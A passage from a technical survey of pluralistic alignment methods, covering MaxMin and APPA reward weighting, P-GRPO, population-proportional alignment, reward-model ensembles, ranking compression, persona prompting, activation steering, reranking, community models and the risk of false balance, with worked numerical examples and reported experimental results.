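The server keeps a running score for each group, made up of 80% of the previous score and 20% of the group's latest average reward, so one unusual batch can't change the weights much. It then sets

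weight ∝ exp((1 − running score) / 0.1)

and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If two groups have running scores of 0.70 and 0.60, their weights are 27% and 73%. If the scores are 0.75 and 0.55, the weights are 12% and 88%. The lower group dominates, but the other still has some influence.

To combine the rewards, APPA multiplies each group's reward by its weight, takes the exponential, averages over groups and takes the logarithm. Because the weights already add up to 1 and the formula also averages, the combined reward shrinks as the number of groups grows. With eight equally weighted groups that each have a reward of 0.8, it is only 0.1. A developer should correct this by rescaling the combined reward. Otherwise, the KL penalty in this example becomes eight times as strong by comparison, and the reward jumps back to 0.8 whenever the fairness index reaches 0.99 and APPA switches to a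 plain average.

Srewa and colleagues compared APPA with a plain average and with training on the minimum, using three small open models and two collections of opinion surveys. On questions from international surveys, where each group was a country, the models predicted what percentage of people would choose each option. APPA had the highest average score and the highest worst-group score for all three models. With Gemma-2-2B, these scores were 0.861 and 0.843 on a scale from 0 to 1. APPA improved the worst group's score by up to 28% over plain averaging.

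There were two exceptions on OpinionQA, the American survey collection. With the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, training on the minimum across groups gave a higher average score than APPA (0.823 against 0.780). When Llama-3.2-3B had to rank the options, APPA had the higher average (0.499 against 0.434) but a slightly lower worst-group score (0.285 against 0.294).

Training on the minimum often produced a lower minimum than APPA did, which is surprising because a model that fully achieved the MaxMin objective would, by definition, have the highest possible worst-group score. One explanation is that learning from a single group at a time wastes information, so training stops well short of the goal. Another is that training had a different goal, because it took the minimum separately for each question. This penalizes a model that favors one group on some questions and another group on others, even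 if both do well on average. If two groups receive rewards of 1 and 0 on half the questions and 0 and 1 on the rest, the minimum is 0 on every question, but each group averages 0.5.

The scores also depend on a model of public opinion. Many countries had answers to only some of the questions, so a network called PluralLLM predicted each group's answers. These predictions were both the training targets and the standard for the final scores. If PluralLLM misjudges a small group, APPA will learn the mistake and receive higher scores for it.

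### Normalizing rewards within groups

Training can also treat groups unequally because some preferences are easier to satisfy. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a majority whose rewards average about 0.8 and a minority whose rewards average about 0.3. An answer that the minority scores at 0.4 is better than usual for that group, but training that compares it with the mixed average of 0.55 would discourage it.

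P-GRPO modifies Group Relative Policy Optimization. The ordinary version generates several answers to a prompt, subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Training makes answers with a positive result more likely. P-GRPO instead uses the average and standard deviation of all past rewards for the user's preference group. If the minority group's past rewards have an average of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, an answer with a reward of 0.4 scores (0.4 − 0.3) / 0.1 = +1.

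This explanation fits poorly with the paper's own equations. In them, the model receives a description of the user's preferences, and ordinary Group Relative Policy Optimization compares only answers for that user, so it never averages the two groups' rewards together. P-GRPO adds a record of each group's past rewards. Suppose four answers to a minority user score 0.40, 0.41, 0.42 and 0.43. The ordinary method discourages two of them, assigning −1.3 and −0.4, although all four score higher than this group's answers usually do. P-GRPO assigns all four values between +1.0 and +1.3.

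In theory, subtracting a different average changes how noisy the updates are but not their long-run direction, so the likely benefit is steadier learning for every group. P-GRPO does not favor the worst-served group, and a group that supplies 5% of the prompts still gets 5% of the updates.

In the main test, Qwen3-8B had to pick the next movie a person watched from four candidates, based on the viewing history of 6,000 people. It was right 65.8% of the time when trained with P-GRPO and 63.8% with the ordinary method. Using ten preference groups also worked better than treating everyone as one group, so some of the benefit came from the grouping. But the two-point gain in overall accuracy could come entirely from large groups, so it doesn't show that small ones benefited. Because the model is told whose preferences to serve, P-GRPO is a tool for steerable pluralism and does not resolve conflicts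 between people who must share an answer.

### From length and tone to contested values

Length, tone and taste in movies are convenient for experiments because researchers can easily create or measure these preferences. Researchers can use them to show that separate rewards change a model's behavior in the intended direction. Contested values are harder to study, partly because people who disagree about values also differ in the style they prefer, and clustering groups people by whichever difference best predicts their choices.

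Suppose half the comparisons in a dataset concern length and half concern a moral question. On length, half of people choose the shorter answer 70% of the time, and the other half choose it 30% of the time. On the moral question, 98% of people choose A 90% of the time, and the other 2% choose B 90% of the time. If the program can form only two groups, separating people by length reduces the loss on the length comparisons by 0.082, while separating the 2% from everyone else reduces the loss on the moral comparisons by only 0.034.

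Expectation-maximization will therefore tend to form one group that prefers short answers and one that prefers long ones, with the moral minority scattered across both. MaxMin training would then protect the preference for short answers, and the moral view would be lost much as it was under a pooled reward. Separating out the moral minority becomes about as worthwhile as splitting people by length preference only when the minority reaches 5% of the population. A developer who cares about a particular disagreement should cluster people using only comparisons about that subject, or ask them for their views.

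Simulated annotators hide this difficulty, because an annotator instructed to prefer concise answers has no other tastes. They also make each group unusually consistent. The surveys that Srewa and colleagues used cover religion, politics and other disputed subjects, so they come closer to contested values than the movie-review tests. But Grief-Albert and colleagues' results showed that stating percentages is different from answering a user.

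A more demanding test would recruit people who disagree about one moral or political question, with the minority making up 5% or less of the participants, and keep their differences in style. Every method, including the pooled baseline, would train on the same unbalanced comparisons, and new members of both groups would judge the answers. If a shared model again beat the original for both sides, the judges would need to say whether its answers represented their view better or were just better written.

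## Training in proportion to each view's support

MaxMin-RLHF requires knowing or inferring which annotators belong to the same group, and it gives a tiny group as much weight as a huge one. Proportional alignment instead ties a view's chance of appearing to the share of people who hold it. Kim and colleagues, who objected that a near-tie can swing a model from one answer to the other, propose a version called population-proportional alignment, which needs only ordinary pairwise comparisons, without group labels. It treats everyone who ranks the same answer first as one group, so an answer's support is the share of people who rank it first.

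### Two axioms

The proportionality axiom sets a minimum for every answer:

probability of the answer ≥ α × its share of first choices

At α = 1, the probabilities match the shares exactly. At α = 0.5, an answer that 20% of people rank first must appear at least 10% of the time. The value of α may vary with the population but must be above zero.

The manipulation axiom limits what a group can achieve by lying about its preferences. However its members misreport, their favorite's probability may not exceed

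γ × the group's share + (1 − γ)

for some fixed γ above zero. With γ at 1/2, a group with 20% of the population can never push its favorite above 60%.

RLHF without a KL penalty violates both axioms. It always gives the answer with the highest reward, so every other answer has zero probability, however many people support it. People can also get an answer they prefer by lying about their rankings. Suppose 30% of people rank three answers A, B, C; 45% rank them B, A, C; and 25% rank them C, A, B. RLHF follows the Borda rule, which here gives two points for a first place and one for a second. A averages 1.3 points and B 1.2, so the model always gives A. If the 45% pretend to rank A last, A falls to 0.85 points and the model always gives B.

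Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) does no better. It compares answers from two policies by the share of people who prefer one to the other, rather than by a single reward, and trains toward a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. The social choice overview by Halpern and colleagues explains that this can handle circular preferences, which a single reward cannot. But if one answer beats every other answer in a head-to-head majority vote (a Condorcet winner), NLHF always gives that answer, so a view with 49% support can be left out entirely.

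In an example adapted from Kim and colleagues, 34.3% of people favor A, 32.3% favor B and 33.3% favor C, and each group is evenly split on which of the other two answers it prefers. A narrowly beats both rivals, so NLHF always gives A. If C's supporters all claim to prefer B to A, the preferences form a cycle in which B easily beats A, A barely beats C, and C barely beats B. C's only loss is narrow, and NLHF now gives C 94% of the time.

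RLHF underrepresents minority views because it maximizes the reward. A model could instead choose between two answers with the Bradley-Terry probabilities, rather than always taking the one with the higher score. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a model affects everyone's average welfare exactly as if it copied a randomly drawn annotator's choice on each prompt. The proof assumes that people's utilities are linear in a fixed set of features and that users ask the same mix of questions that annotators judged. Training with a beta of 1 from a neutral start produces the Bradley-Terry probabilities, as in the 90–10 example.

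### Why comparisons do not reveal first choices

Drawing one person at random and giving that person's favorite answer represents views in exact proportion to their support. Social choice theorists call this rule random dictatorship. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's report matters only when that person is drawn. According to *Mechanisms that play a game, not toss a coin* (2023), a 1977 theorem by Allan Gibbard shows that no other rule both removes the incentive to lie and never picks an answer that everyone considers worse than some alternative. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) suggests that a pretrained language model resembles a random dictatorship, with people weighted by how much text they wrote.

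The obstacle is that pooled comparisons do not determine first choices. Kim and colleagues give two populations:

- One third rank the answers A, B, C; one third rank them B, A, C; and one third rank them C, A, B.
- Two thirds rank them A, B, C, and one third rank them C, B, A.

In both populations, A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, each by two to one. But B is the favorite of a third of the first population and of nobody in the second. A method that uses only these pairwise vote shares must give both populations the same policy, so it cannot be proportional for both.

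The ambiguity grows with the number of answers. Suppose people split evenly between every pair of ten answers. The safest policy gives each answer 10% of the time, but half the population could rank one of them first while the other half ranks it last, which would make α only 0.2. Kim and colleagues prove that, with M answers, no method based on pairwise shares can guarantee an α above 2/M for every population.

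Developers who can still choose how to collect data should avoid the problem by asking annotators to compare more than two answers at a time. An annotator who picks the best of four, as in Community Alignment, directly reveals a first choice among those four.

### A bound that the data do provide

Everyone who ranks A first also prefers A to B, to C and to every other answer. The share of people who prefer A to any particular rival must therefore be at least as large as A's share of first choices. A's lowest pairwise score is the tightest of these limits:

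A's share of first choices ≤ the smallest share of people who prefer A to any one rival

Suppose 50% of people rank three answers A, B, C; 30% rank them B, A, C; and 20% rank them C, B, A. A and B tie at 50%, and each beats C by 80% to 20%. The bounds are therefore 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.2 for C. Kim and colleagues' rule divides each bound by their sum, 1.2.

| Answer | Bound | Probability under the rule | True share of first choices | Probability / share |
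|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 1.39 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.83 |

*The rule applied to the three-ranking example.*

No share can exceed its bound, so every answer gets at least 1/1.2 = 0.83 of its share. A developer can calculate this minimum from the comparisons without knowing the true shares. A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to the same data, however, gives A and B equal rewards and C a reward ln 4 lower. With a beta of 0.1 and a starting model that favors none of the answers, the tuned model would give C about once in two million answers.

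The rule chooses B too often and A too rarely, but no method could use these comparisons to tell A and B apart, because swapping the two names leaves every vote share unchanged. C's true support is also uncertain, because the same shares would arise if 30% of people ranked the answers A, B, C; 30% ranked them B, A, C; 20% ranked them A, C, B; and 20% ranked them B, C, A. C would then be nobody's favorite, but the rule would choose it one time in six.

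A group can still gain by lying, within limits. If A's supporters claim to rank B last, B's bound falls to 0.3, the bounds add up to 1, and A rises from 42% to 50%, which makes the result exactly proportional. Kim and colleagues prove that no group can raise its favorite above the midpoint between its own share and 100%. This limit is loose for small groups, since it would let a 10% group reach 55%, but a tighter limit applies when the favorite's bound is low. If that bound is 0.3, the same group could reach at most 25%.

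The rule also gives a view more probability when several candidate responses express it in nearly the same words. Suppose the candidates include a paraphrase of A, and people choose between the two versions by tossing a coin. Each version has a bound of 0.5, so the bounds add up to 1.7. The view that A expresses gets 59% of the probability instead of 42%, and C falls to 12%. Under random dictatorship, the two versions would share A's 50%. A developer who uses the rule should therefore merge answers that express the same view before calculating the bounds.

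### Trading proportionality for majority support

No policy can always follow the Condorcet winner and remain proportional. If 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, following the winner means giving A every time, which leaves B with nothing. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that moves gradually between the two goals:

probability ∝ bound × exp(s × bound)

The paper calls this setting beta, but this report calls it s to avoid confusion with the strength of the KL penalty, which is unrelated. When s is zero, the formula is the original rule. As s grows, the probability concentrates on the answer with the highest bound, which is the Condorcet winner if one exists.

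The three-ranking example has no Condorcet winner because A and B tie. Moving five percentage points of support from the ranking B, A, C to A, B, C makes A the winner, with bounds of 0.55, 0.45 and 0.2.

| s | A (55% support) | B (25%) | C (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.8% | 37.5% | 16.7% |
| 1 | 50.1% | 37.1% | 12.8% |
| 10 | 76.2% | 22.9% | 0.8% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |

*How often the model gives each answer as s rises.*

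C almost disappears well before B does, so an intermediate setting of s can preserve some of B while nearly eliminating C. A developer should choose s by checking how often the smallest view that matters appears, rather than how often the leading view does.

### What the experiments found

Kim and colleagues first tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies, using samples of 100,000 comparisons. RLHF's choices beat a randomly chosen movie 77.8% of the time and NLHF's 77.1%, but α was zero for both. With s at zero, the new rule had an α of 0.49, so even the most underrepresented favorite got about half its share. Its win rate was 59.9%, not far above the 50% that random choice would get. Raising s brought the win rate up to RLHF's level and α down to zero. A group that lied gained 6.1 percentage points on average under RLHF and 1.2 under NLHF, but less than 0.1 under the new rule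 with s at 1.

A language model can give too many answers to compare every pair, so the method trains in two steps. First, a selector model learns which rival each answer fares worst against, which gives an estimate of the answer's bound. The language model then learns to match the normalized bounds. This takes about as much computation as RLHF and more than DPO.

The researchers applied it to Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on three tasks. One task had 1,000 simulated people rank ten colors. The other two reused preference pairs from the MaxMin-RLHF experiments, one between school-level and expert-level answers and the other between friendly and unfriendly ones. In each pair, 80% of the simulated annotators preferred the first option.

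| Task | α, new rule | α, DPO | Win rate, new rule | Win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorite color | 0.088 | 0.000 | 61.6% | 85.7% |
| Level of expertise | 0.143 | 0.132 | 76.1% | 77.0% |
| Tone | 0.501 | 0.379 | 84.0% | 84.8% |

*Results with s at zero. Win rates are against the original model.*

The new rule was more proportional than DPO every time, but much less proportional than the theory predicts. With only two kinds of answer, the bounds are 0.8 and 0.2, which add up to 1, so α should be 1. If the minority's answer is the underrepresented one, as the high win rates suggest, expert-level answers appeared about 3% of the time and unfriendly ones about 10%, when each should have appeared 20% of the time.

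Kim and colleagues attribute part of the problem to errors by GPT-4.1, which sorted the generated answers into groups. Those errors cannot explain the problem on the color task, where the researchers read the probabilities directly from the model. In a separate simulation that generated rankings in the same way for 20 options, the average guarantee was 0.34, almost four times what the trained model achieved with ten options. The rule is sound, but there is little evidence yet that this training method can make a language model follow it.

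### A small set of reward models

Another way to preserve a population's disagreements is to keep several reward models, each with its own consistent preferences. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) gives each reward model a weight and requires the set to reproduce the annotators' vote shares. If 80% of annotators prefer A to C, reward models with 80% of the weight should too. The developer can then tune one language model for each reward model. To answer users, the developer can pick a language model at random according to the weights, show answers from several, or let users choose one.

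Finding a set of reward models that matches every share perfectly is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt, but a small set can come close. If a developer could copy the preferences of 25 randomly drawn annotators, the typical error in the vote share for any pair of answers would be at most 10 percentage points. Using 100 annotators would lower that limit to 5 points. The researchers prove a similar guarantee for reward models, in which the number needed is inversely proportional to the permitted average squared error.

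That average error is a poor measure of how well small minorities are represented. Omitting a view held by 2% of people changes a vote share by at most two points, and 25 random draws would miss the view 60% of the time. The researchers also show how to exclude extreme views by removing reward models that disagree unusually often with the population. This test would also exclude a sincere minority that disagrees with most people on many questions.

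To build a set, the researchers train one reward model, train the next on the errors that remain, and repeat. On four datasets, sets of two to four models often matched vote shares better than any single model that always sides with the majority could. That is a weak baseline, since an ordinary Bradley-Terry model also predicts shares between 0 and 100%. A set's advantage is that each member can guide a separate language model. The researchers checked that the members ranked answers differently, but did not use the members to tune language models.

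First choices also remain ambiguous with a set of reward models. In the three-ranking example, two different sets match every comparison, but one gives 20% of its weight to a model that ranks C first and the other gives such models no weight. A system that picks a reward model at random by weight and outputs its first choice could therefore produce C a fifth of the time or never, depending on the set.

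### Low-rank reward models and voting

If the data include annotator IDs, a developer can estimate each person's preferences without training a full reward model for each of them. Like SharedRep-RLHF, a low-rank reward model learns a few shared traits from everyone's data, but it weights those traits separately for each person rather than each group, so adding a person only requires estimating a few weights.

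*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) uses these personal reward models as a jury. A language model generates several answers, each juror's reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. In a test with simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, 20 comparisons per juror were enough to predict 86% to 91% of the jurors' preferences between pairs of new answers.

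The voting rule mattered most when the jurors disagreed. On gender equality and marriage, juries drawn equally from all three centuries usually chose the 16th-century jury's answer under plurality and instant-runoff voting, which count first preferences. They usually chose the 20th-century jury's answer under the Borda and Copeland rules, which take more account of lower preferences.

None of these rules is proportional, because each vote has a single winner. If 70% of jurors agree on every question, the other 30% can lose every time. A developer who wants proportional results could use the same jury but draw one juror at random for each prompt. The test was also easy, because Freedman set the jurors' values by hand and gave the system the six moral dimensions the jurors used. With real people, the shared traits might again leave out whatever matters to a small minority.

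### Compressing many rankings into a few

A developer may also have to decide which few preferences should stand for thousands. Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, start with n people's full rankings and produce k rankings to represent them. Each output ranking speaks for n/k people, so a pattern shared by at least t × n/k people should appear in at least t output rankings. The paper applies this principle to three kinds of pattern:

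- **Positional proportionality** preserves how often an answer appears in the top one, top two and so on.
- **Proportionality for solid coalitions** protects people who place the same set of answers at the top, in any order.
- **Pairwise proportionality** preserves how many people prefer one answer to another.

Suppose ten people hold the rankings from the earlier example: five rank A, B, C; three rank B, A, C; and two rank C, B, A. With five output rankings, each stands for two people, and three copies of A, B, C plus one of each other ranking satisfy all three requirements. With two output rankings, each stands for five people, so C's two supporters are too few to be guaranteed one. Protecting a view with 1% support in this way requires at least 100 output rankings.

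Positional proportionality and proportionality for solid coalitions can always be satisfied, and a computer can efficiently find outputs that satisfy either one. Pairwise proportionality, the closest to ordinary preference data, is sometimes impossible. For any number of outputs k of at least 2 and any number of people n of at least k + 2, the researchers construct rankings that no k outputs can represent. Such cases may be rare, since the construction for four people and two outputs uses 24 answers, and an exhaustive search found no failures with seven or fewer.

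Relaxing the requirement can also make it meaningless. If a preference needs twice as many supporters to earn each place, a developer can satisfy the requirement by using an arbitrary ranking for half the outputs and its reverse for the rest.

The guarantee holds again when disagreement has a simple structure. All three requirements can hold together if rankings are single-peaked, meaning that the answers fit on a line, such as from least to most regulation, and each person likes an answer less the farther it is from their favorite in either direction. Pairwise proportionality and protection for solid coalitions can hold together if rankings are single-crossing. In that case, the people fit on a line so that, for any two answers, everyone up to some point prefers one and everyone beyond it prefers the other.

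Rankings can be single-peaked only if, among any three answers, at least one is nobody's last choice of the three. The three-ranking example meets this condition because nobody ranks B last. Disagreements that mix politics, religion and writing style will often fail it. The method also needs everyone's full ranking, which most preference datasets lack, and someone still has to turn the output rankings into reward models.

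*The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) seeks proportionality in a single scoring rule. If 20% of people share a way of ranking items, the rule should agree with them on at least 20% of pairs. Such a rule needs no random draws and prevents a group from losing every comparison. But the 20% target is low, since a random ranking would agree with the group on half the pairs on average. The rule could also meet its target on pairs that hardly matter to the group.

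### When to draw answers at random

Random draws suit requests where many answers would do and a disappointing one does little harm, such as a story idea or a movie suggestion. They are harder to defend for medical or legal advice, where two people in the same situation could get opposite recommendations by chance. Developers also have to decide how often to draw. A model that draws a new view for every reply may contradict itself within a conversation, but drawing only once per conversation shows the user only one view.

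Even when answers across all users reflect each view in proportion to its support, a user who asks once has an 80% chance of missing a view with 20% support. Showing each user several answers helps, but only to a degree. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) describes a worst case in which people are equally likely to prefer any answer. In that case, a user who receives k answers has a k/(k + 1) chance of finding one at least as good as a given alternative, which is 50% for one answer and 80% for four.

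Drawing by first choice can also exclude a compromise that everyone rates highly. Suppose nine equal groups each value their own favorite at 10 and the other groups' favorites at 0, and everyone values a tenth answer at 9. Random dictatorship never gives the tenth answer, so each group gets an average of 1.1 instead of 9. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) proves that this kind of loss can grow in proportion to the number of options. Nash welfare, discussed earlier, would favor the compromise.

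Kim and colleagues' rule does slightly better here, by accident. In the earlier case, 80% of people rank A, B, C and 20% rank C, B, A, with B as the compromise. The rule's bounds for A, B and C are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, so B appears 17% of the time although nobody ranks it first. This happens because the rule allows for the possibility that B is someone's favorite, which the comparisons cannot rule out.

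First choices also don't show how strongly people feel. If 99% of people gain 1 point from A and 1% lose 200, A does more harm than good in total, but a proportional draw selects A 99% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how bad such cases can get. They found a more moderate loss when they estimated the preferences of 2,387 Community Alignment annotators. Even so, random dictatorship left some annotators worse off than choosing between answers by coin toss would have.

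Proportional training may not be enough for a very small minority, even when it works perfectly. A view with 1% support appears in one answer out of 100. Someone who asks 20 questions where that view is relevant has an 82% chance of never seeing it.

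## Adding missing perspectives to a trained model's answers

Someone who asks a proportionally trained model a single question still sees only one view. A developer can often get the model to present several views in one answer without retraining it. The easiest way is to add a sentence to the prompt, and the most laborious is to train extra models on different communities' own writing and combine them with the main one. All these corrections are easy to undo, but they can distort the views they add.

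### Instructions to present several views

A developer can add a standing instruction to every request, which requires no data. Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, tested "Make sure your response reflects diverse values and perspectives" as a baseline for their method. On international opinion surveys, the instruction moved ChatGPT's answers closer to the public's (the average distance fell from 0.435 to 0.390) but moved Llama-2-13B's slightly further away (0.322 to 0.337). When ChatGPT had to predict the most common answer in a given American group, the instruction lowered its accuracy from 53% to 49%. In free-text answers, the models often followed a template of "on one hand", "on the other" and "therefore".

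Newer models follow instructions better, but a general instruction still leaves the choice of views to the model, and it may omit the same ones as before. Naming the missing view is safer, as it is with negatively correlated sampling.

### Speaking as a member of a group

A developer can tell the model whose standpoint to take instead of asking it for varied answers. The developer describes a person or place in the prompt, repeats this for each group, and shows or merges the answers. The only data the developer needs is a list of groups.

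Naming a country in the prompt works well for drawing out local knowledge. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) give the example of GPT-4o, which said in Japanese that pumpkins are orange but correctly answered "green" when the question mentioned Japan. On multiple-choice questions about names, cities and customs, models usually scored more than 10 percentage points higher when the prompt included "I live in" and a country than when the language of the question was the only clue. But naming the country also made the models' stories more alike, and a judge model rated them as more stereotyped.

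The stereotyping is more serious when models describe a group's opinions and experiences. In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) had 3,200 people answer questions either as members of a group or while imitating one they did not belong to. They compared both sets of answers with those of four models speaking as members of 16 groups. When the models described life in America as a person with impaired vision, their answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons. GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border" when asked about immigration in this role. The researchers attribute the resemblance to the fact that online text rarely identifies its author's group, so an outsider may well have written a text that names one.

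The models in that study date from 2023, but newer ones also exaggerate how much identity determines opinion. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, against two large surveys. Political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' simulated answers. If two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, group membership explains 1.4% of the variation when 56% of one group and 44% of the other say yes, and 67% when the figures are 91% and 9%. At that level, few people disagree with most of their own group. The larger models' answers were at least as stereotyped as those of the smallest one.

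Other work supports both findings. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a study in which simulated people varied less than real ones on 154 of 164 measures. *SimBench* (2025) found that models simulate specific groups less accurately than the general population, although it used questions on which groups differ most. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which models given personas with opinions unusual for their group sometimes reverted to the stereotype. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) adds that models portray some groups in more stereotyped and less varied ways than others, so a prompt that works acceptably for one minority may work badly for another.

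Among the remedies Wang and colleagues tested, replacing "Black man" or "Black woman" with a typical name usually brought the answers closer to what members of those groups wrote. Making the sampling more random did not help enough, because GPT-4 produced nonsense before its answers varied as much as people's. When the goal was only a wide range of answers, personas without sensitive demographic labels worked at least as well as personas with them. To add a missing opinion, it therefore seems better to describe the opinion itself than a group that supposedly holds it, for example with the persona "someone who puts local jobs before cheaper imports".

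### Steering and decoding from a few labeled examples

With access to a model's internal activations, a developer can add a perspective without describing it in every prompt. Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2025), in *Towards Low-Resource Alignment to Diverse Perspectives with Sparse Feedback*, did this with 50 annotated samples:

1. Someone with the perspective comments on each of the 50 inputs.
2. A program runs every input through the model with and without its comment and records the activations at one layer. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network, translates them into a larger set of features, few of which are active at once.
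3. The average difference between the two versions is the steering vector. The program adds it to the model's features for every new input, so no further comments are necessary.

The researchers' second method, pluralistic decoding, needs a comment from each perspective on every new question. It gives each possible next piece of text the score

(1 + α) × ln(probability with the comment) − α × ln(probability without it)

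then adds the scores across perspectives and converts them back to probabilities. Suppose there are only two possible continuations, and a minority's comment raises the probability of one from 5% to 20%. With α at 1 and a single perspective, this formula raises it further, to 54%.

The method also gives more weight to perspectives with higher entropy, or uncertainty, so firm views count for less. Suppose α is 1 and the model gives A and B equal probability without comments. One comment raises the probability of A to 99%, and another lowers it to 40%. The first perspective gets so little weight that the final probability of A is 49%. A developer who wants to protect a firmly held minority view should choose the weights deliberately instead of using entropy.

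| Setting | Llama: distance | Llama: match | Gemma: distance | Gemma: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0.345 | 36.9% | 0.414 | 27.9% |
| Three examples in the prompt | 0.347 | 12.8% | 0.290 | 1.2% |
| Steering, 50 samples | 0.291 | 40.5% | 0.289 | 42.4% |
| Steering and decoding | 0.291 | 39.2% | 0.318 | 41.2% |
| Decoding, comments on every question | 0.245 | 47.9% | 0.239 | 46.2% |

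*Results of Luo and colleagues on international surveys. Distance is zero when the model's distribution equals the public's. Match (the micro-F1 score) is roughly how often the model's top answer was also the public's.*

Steering brought both models closer to the public, and comments on every question brought them closer still. The distance alone can mislead, though, because three examples in the prompt brought Gemma about as close as steering did, even though its top answer hardly ever matched the public's. Language models wrote the comments for these surveys, so the table doesn't show how much 50 human-written comments would help.

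On a legal hate speech task, steering raised Llama's match score from 45% to 85% but lowered Gemma's from 81% to 50%. The best layer to steer varied with the task and the model. Steered models also wrote more nonsense, and Luo and colleagues point out that steering has no equivalent of a KL penalty to limit this.

Veselovsky and colleagues had better results with cultural steering. They subtracted the average activations for prompts without a cultural context from those for prompts with one, and added the difference to the model's activations during generation. The model's answers then suited the culture and were as varied as when the prompt didn't mention it, and the judge model rated them less stereotyped. A steering vector computed from questions about names also worked on questions about cities. Steering may avoid some of the caricature that personas produce, but a typical Turkish name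 is much easier to represent than a disputed moral position.

### Reranking with a group's reward model

Reranking changes which of a model's answers the user sees, without retraining the model. The model writes several candidate answers, a reward model trained on the group's preferences scores them, and the program shows the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-N sampling, needs enough preference data from the group to train the reward model.

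Country reward models are a recent example. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, trained them on PRISM data from seven countries, including Chile, Mexico and Israel. They started from a general reward model and dropped the comparisons on which it already agreed with the country's annotators. They then weighted each remaining comparison by

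exp((general score of the preferred answer − general score of the rejected answer) / β)

where this β controls only the weighting. With β at 1, a comparison counts 0.82 if the general model gives the preferred answer a 45% chance of winning, but only 0.11 if it gives it a 10% chance. The country's sharpest disagreements thus count least. Oh and colleagues do this because such cases may be mistakes or extreme opinions, but they may also be the views most in need of representation.

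With a small reward model, average accuracy rose from 58.6% to 63.4%, compared with 62.1% for ordinary training on all the country's data. With the larger Tülu 3, the best version reached 63.0%, only slightly above the 62.6% before any training. On the comparisons where a country's annotators disagreed with the general model, the small model's best version matched the annotators' choice only 29% of the time. Some of these disagreements are noise, so the model shouldn't match all of them, but a reranker built on it would still usually rank the generally preferred answer above the locally preferred one. A country's reward model also averages over the minorities within that country.

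Oh and colleagues did not use their models to choose answers, but other researchers have tested rerankers. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), a ranker fitted to individual users beat four general reward models on all nine datasets at picking text like the user's own, and it improved with more candidates. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) found only a modest benefit from using separate rewards for adults and children to choose among 16 answers, probably because the answers were too similar.

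A reranker cannot choose a view that none of the candidates expresses. If 4% of a model's answers express traditional values, as Zhang and colleagues' figures implied, 16 candidates have a 48% chance of including one, and 64 have a 93% chance. But with more candidates, a bad answer is also more likely to score well by accident. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that well-tuned best-of-N sampling gives the best achievable win rate under fairly weak conditions, but these include a reasonably good reward model, which is the hardest condition to meet for a small group.

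### Adding community models

Feng and colleagues' own method, Modular Pluralism, supplies views that the main model might not produce by itself. They trained six copies of a small model, Mistral-7B, on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media. This requires a large body of each community's writing but no preference data. Every community model comments on the user's question, and the main model then uses the comments in one of three ways:

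- For Overton pluralism, it summarizes all of them in one answer.
- For steerable pluralism, it picks the comment that best fits a requested perspective and bases its answer on that.
- For distributional pluralism, it answers once with each comment, and the program averages the resulting probabilities, weighted by each community's share of the population.

In the Overton test, the method raised coverage of the values relevant to a situation by 68.5% on average, but coverage was low to begin with. With the six original communities, answers mentioned 15% of the listed values when the main model was Llama-2-13B and 29% when it was ChatGPT. Adding models trained on texts about each continent's culture raised these figures to 25% and 38%.

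Also, only about half of the community comments had a visible effect on the main model's final answer. A view that only one community model expresses may therefore still be lost, so developers should check for it in the final text.

The method's best feature is that a missing perspective can be added by training a small model on a community's texts. Adding a model for Asian culture brought survey answers 5.2% closer to those of people in the countries tested, and adding one for African culture brought them 6.7% closer. Neither addition made the results worse for others. However, the method requires running several extra models for every question. A community model can also repeat a hateful group's propaganda, so someone has to vet the texts it learns from.

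### False balance and misstated support

Any method that adds views can add them where they don't belong. A standing instruction to reflect diverse perspectives encourages false balance, which *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines as presenting opposing views as equally credible despite clear evidence or consensus for one of them. The paper notes that false balance often comes from a sincere wish to be fair. In an example from *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a user asks how vaccines cause autism. The bad answer mentions "various theories" and calls the science "complex and still debated". The good answer explains that scientists overwhelmingly reject the link and that the study behind the claim was fraudulent.

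*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three open models with users who were skeptical of science, and none shifted to false balance. Llama stated the scientific consensus almost three times as often as before. But these models had no instruction to present several views, so the test doesn't show what effect such an instruction would have.

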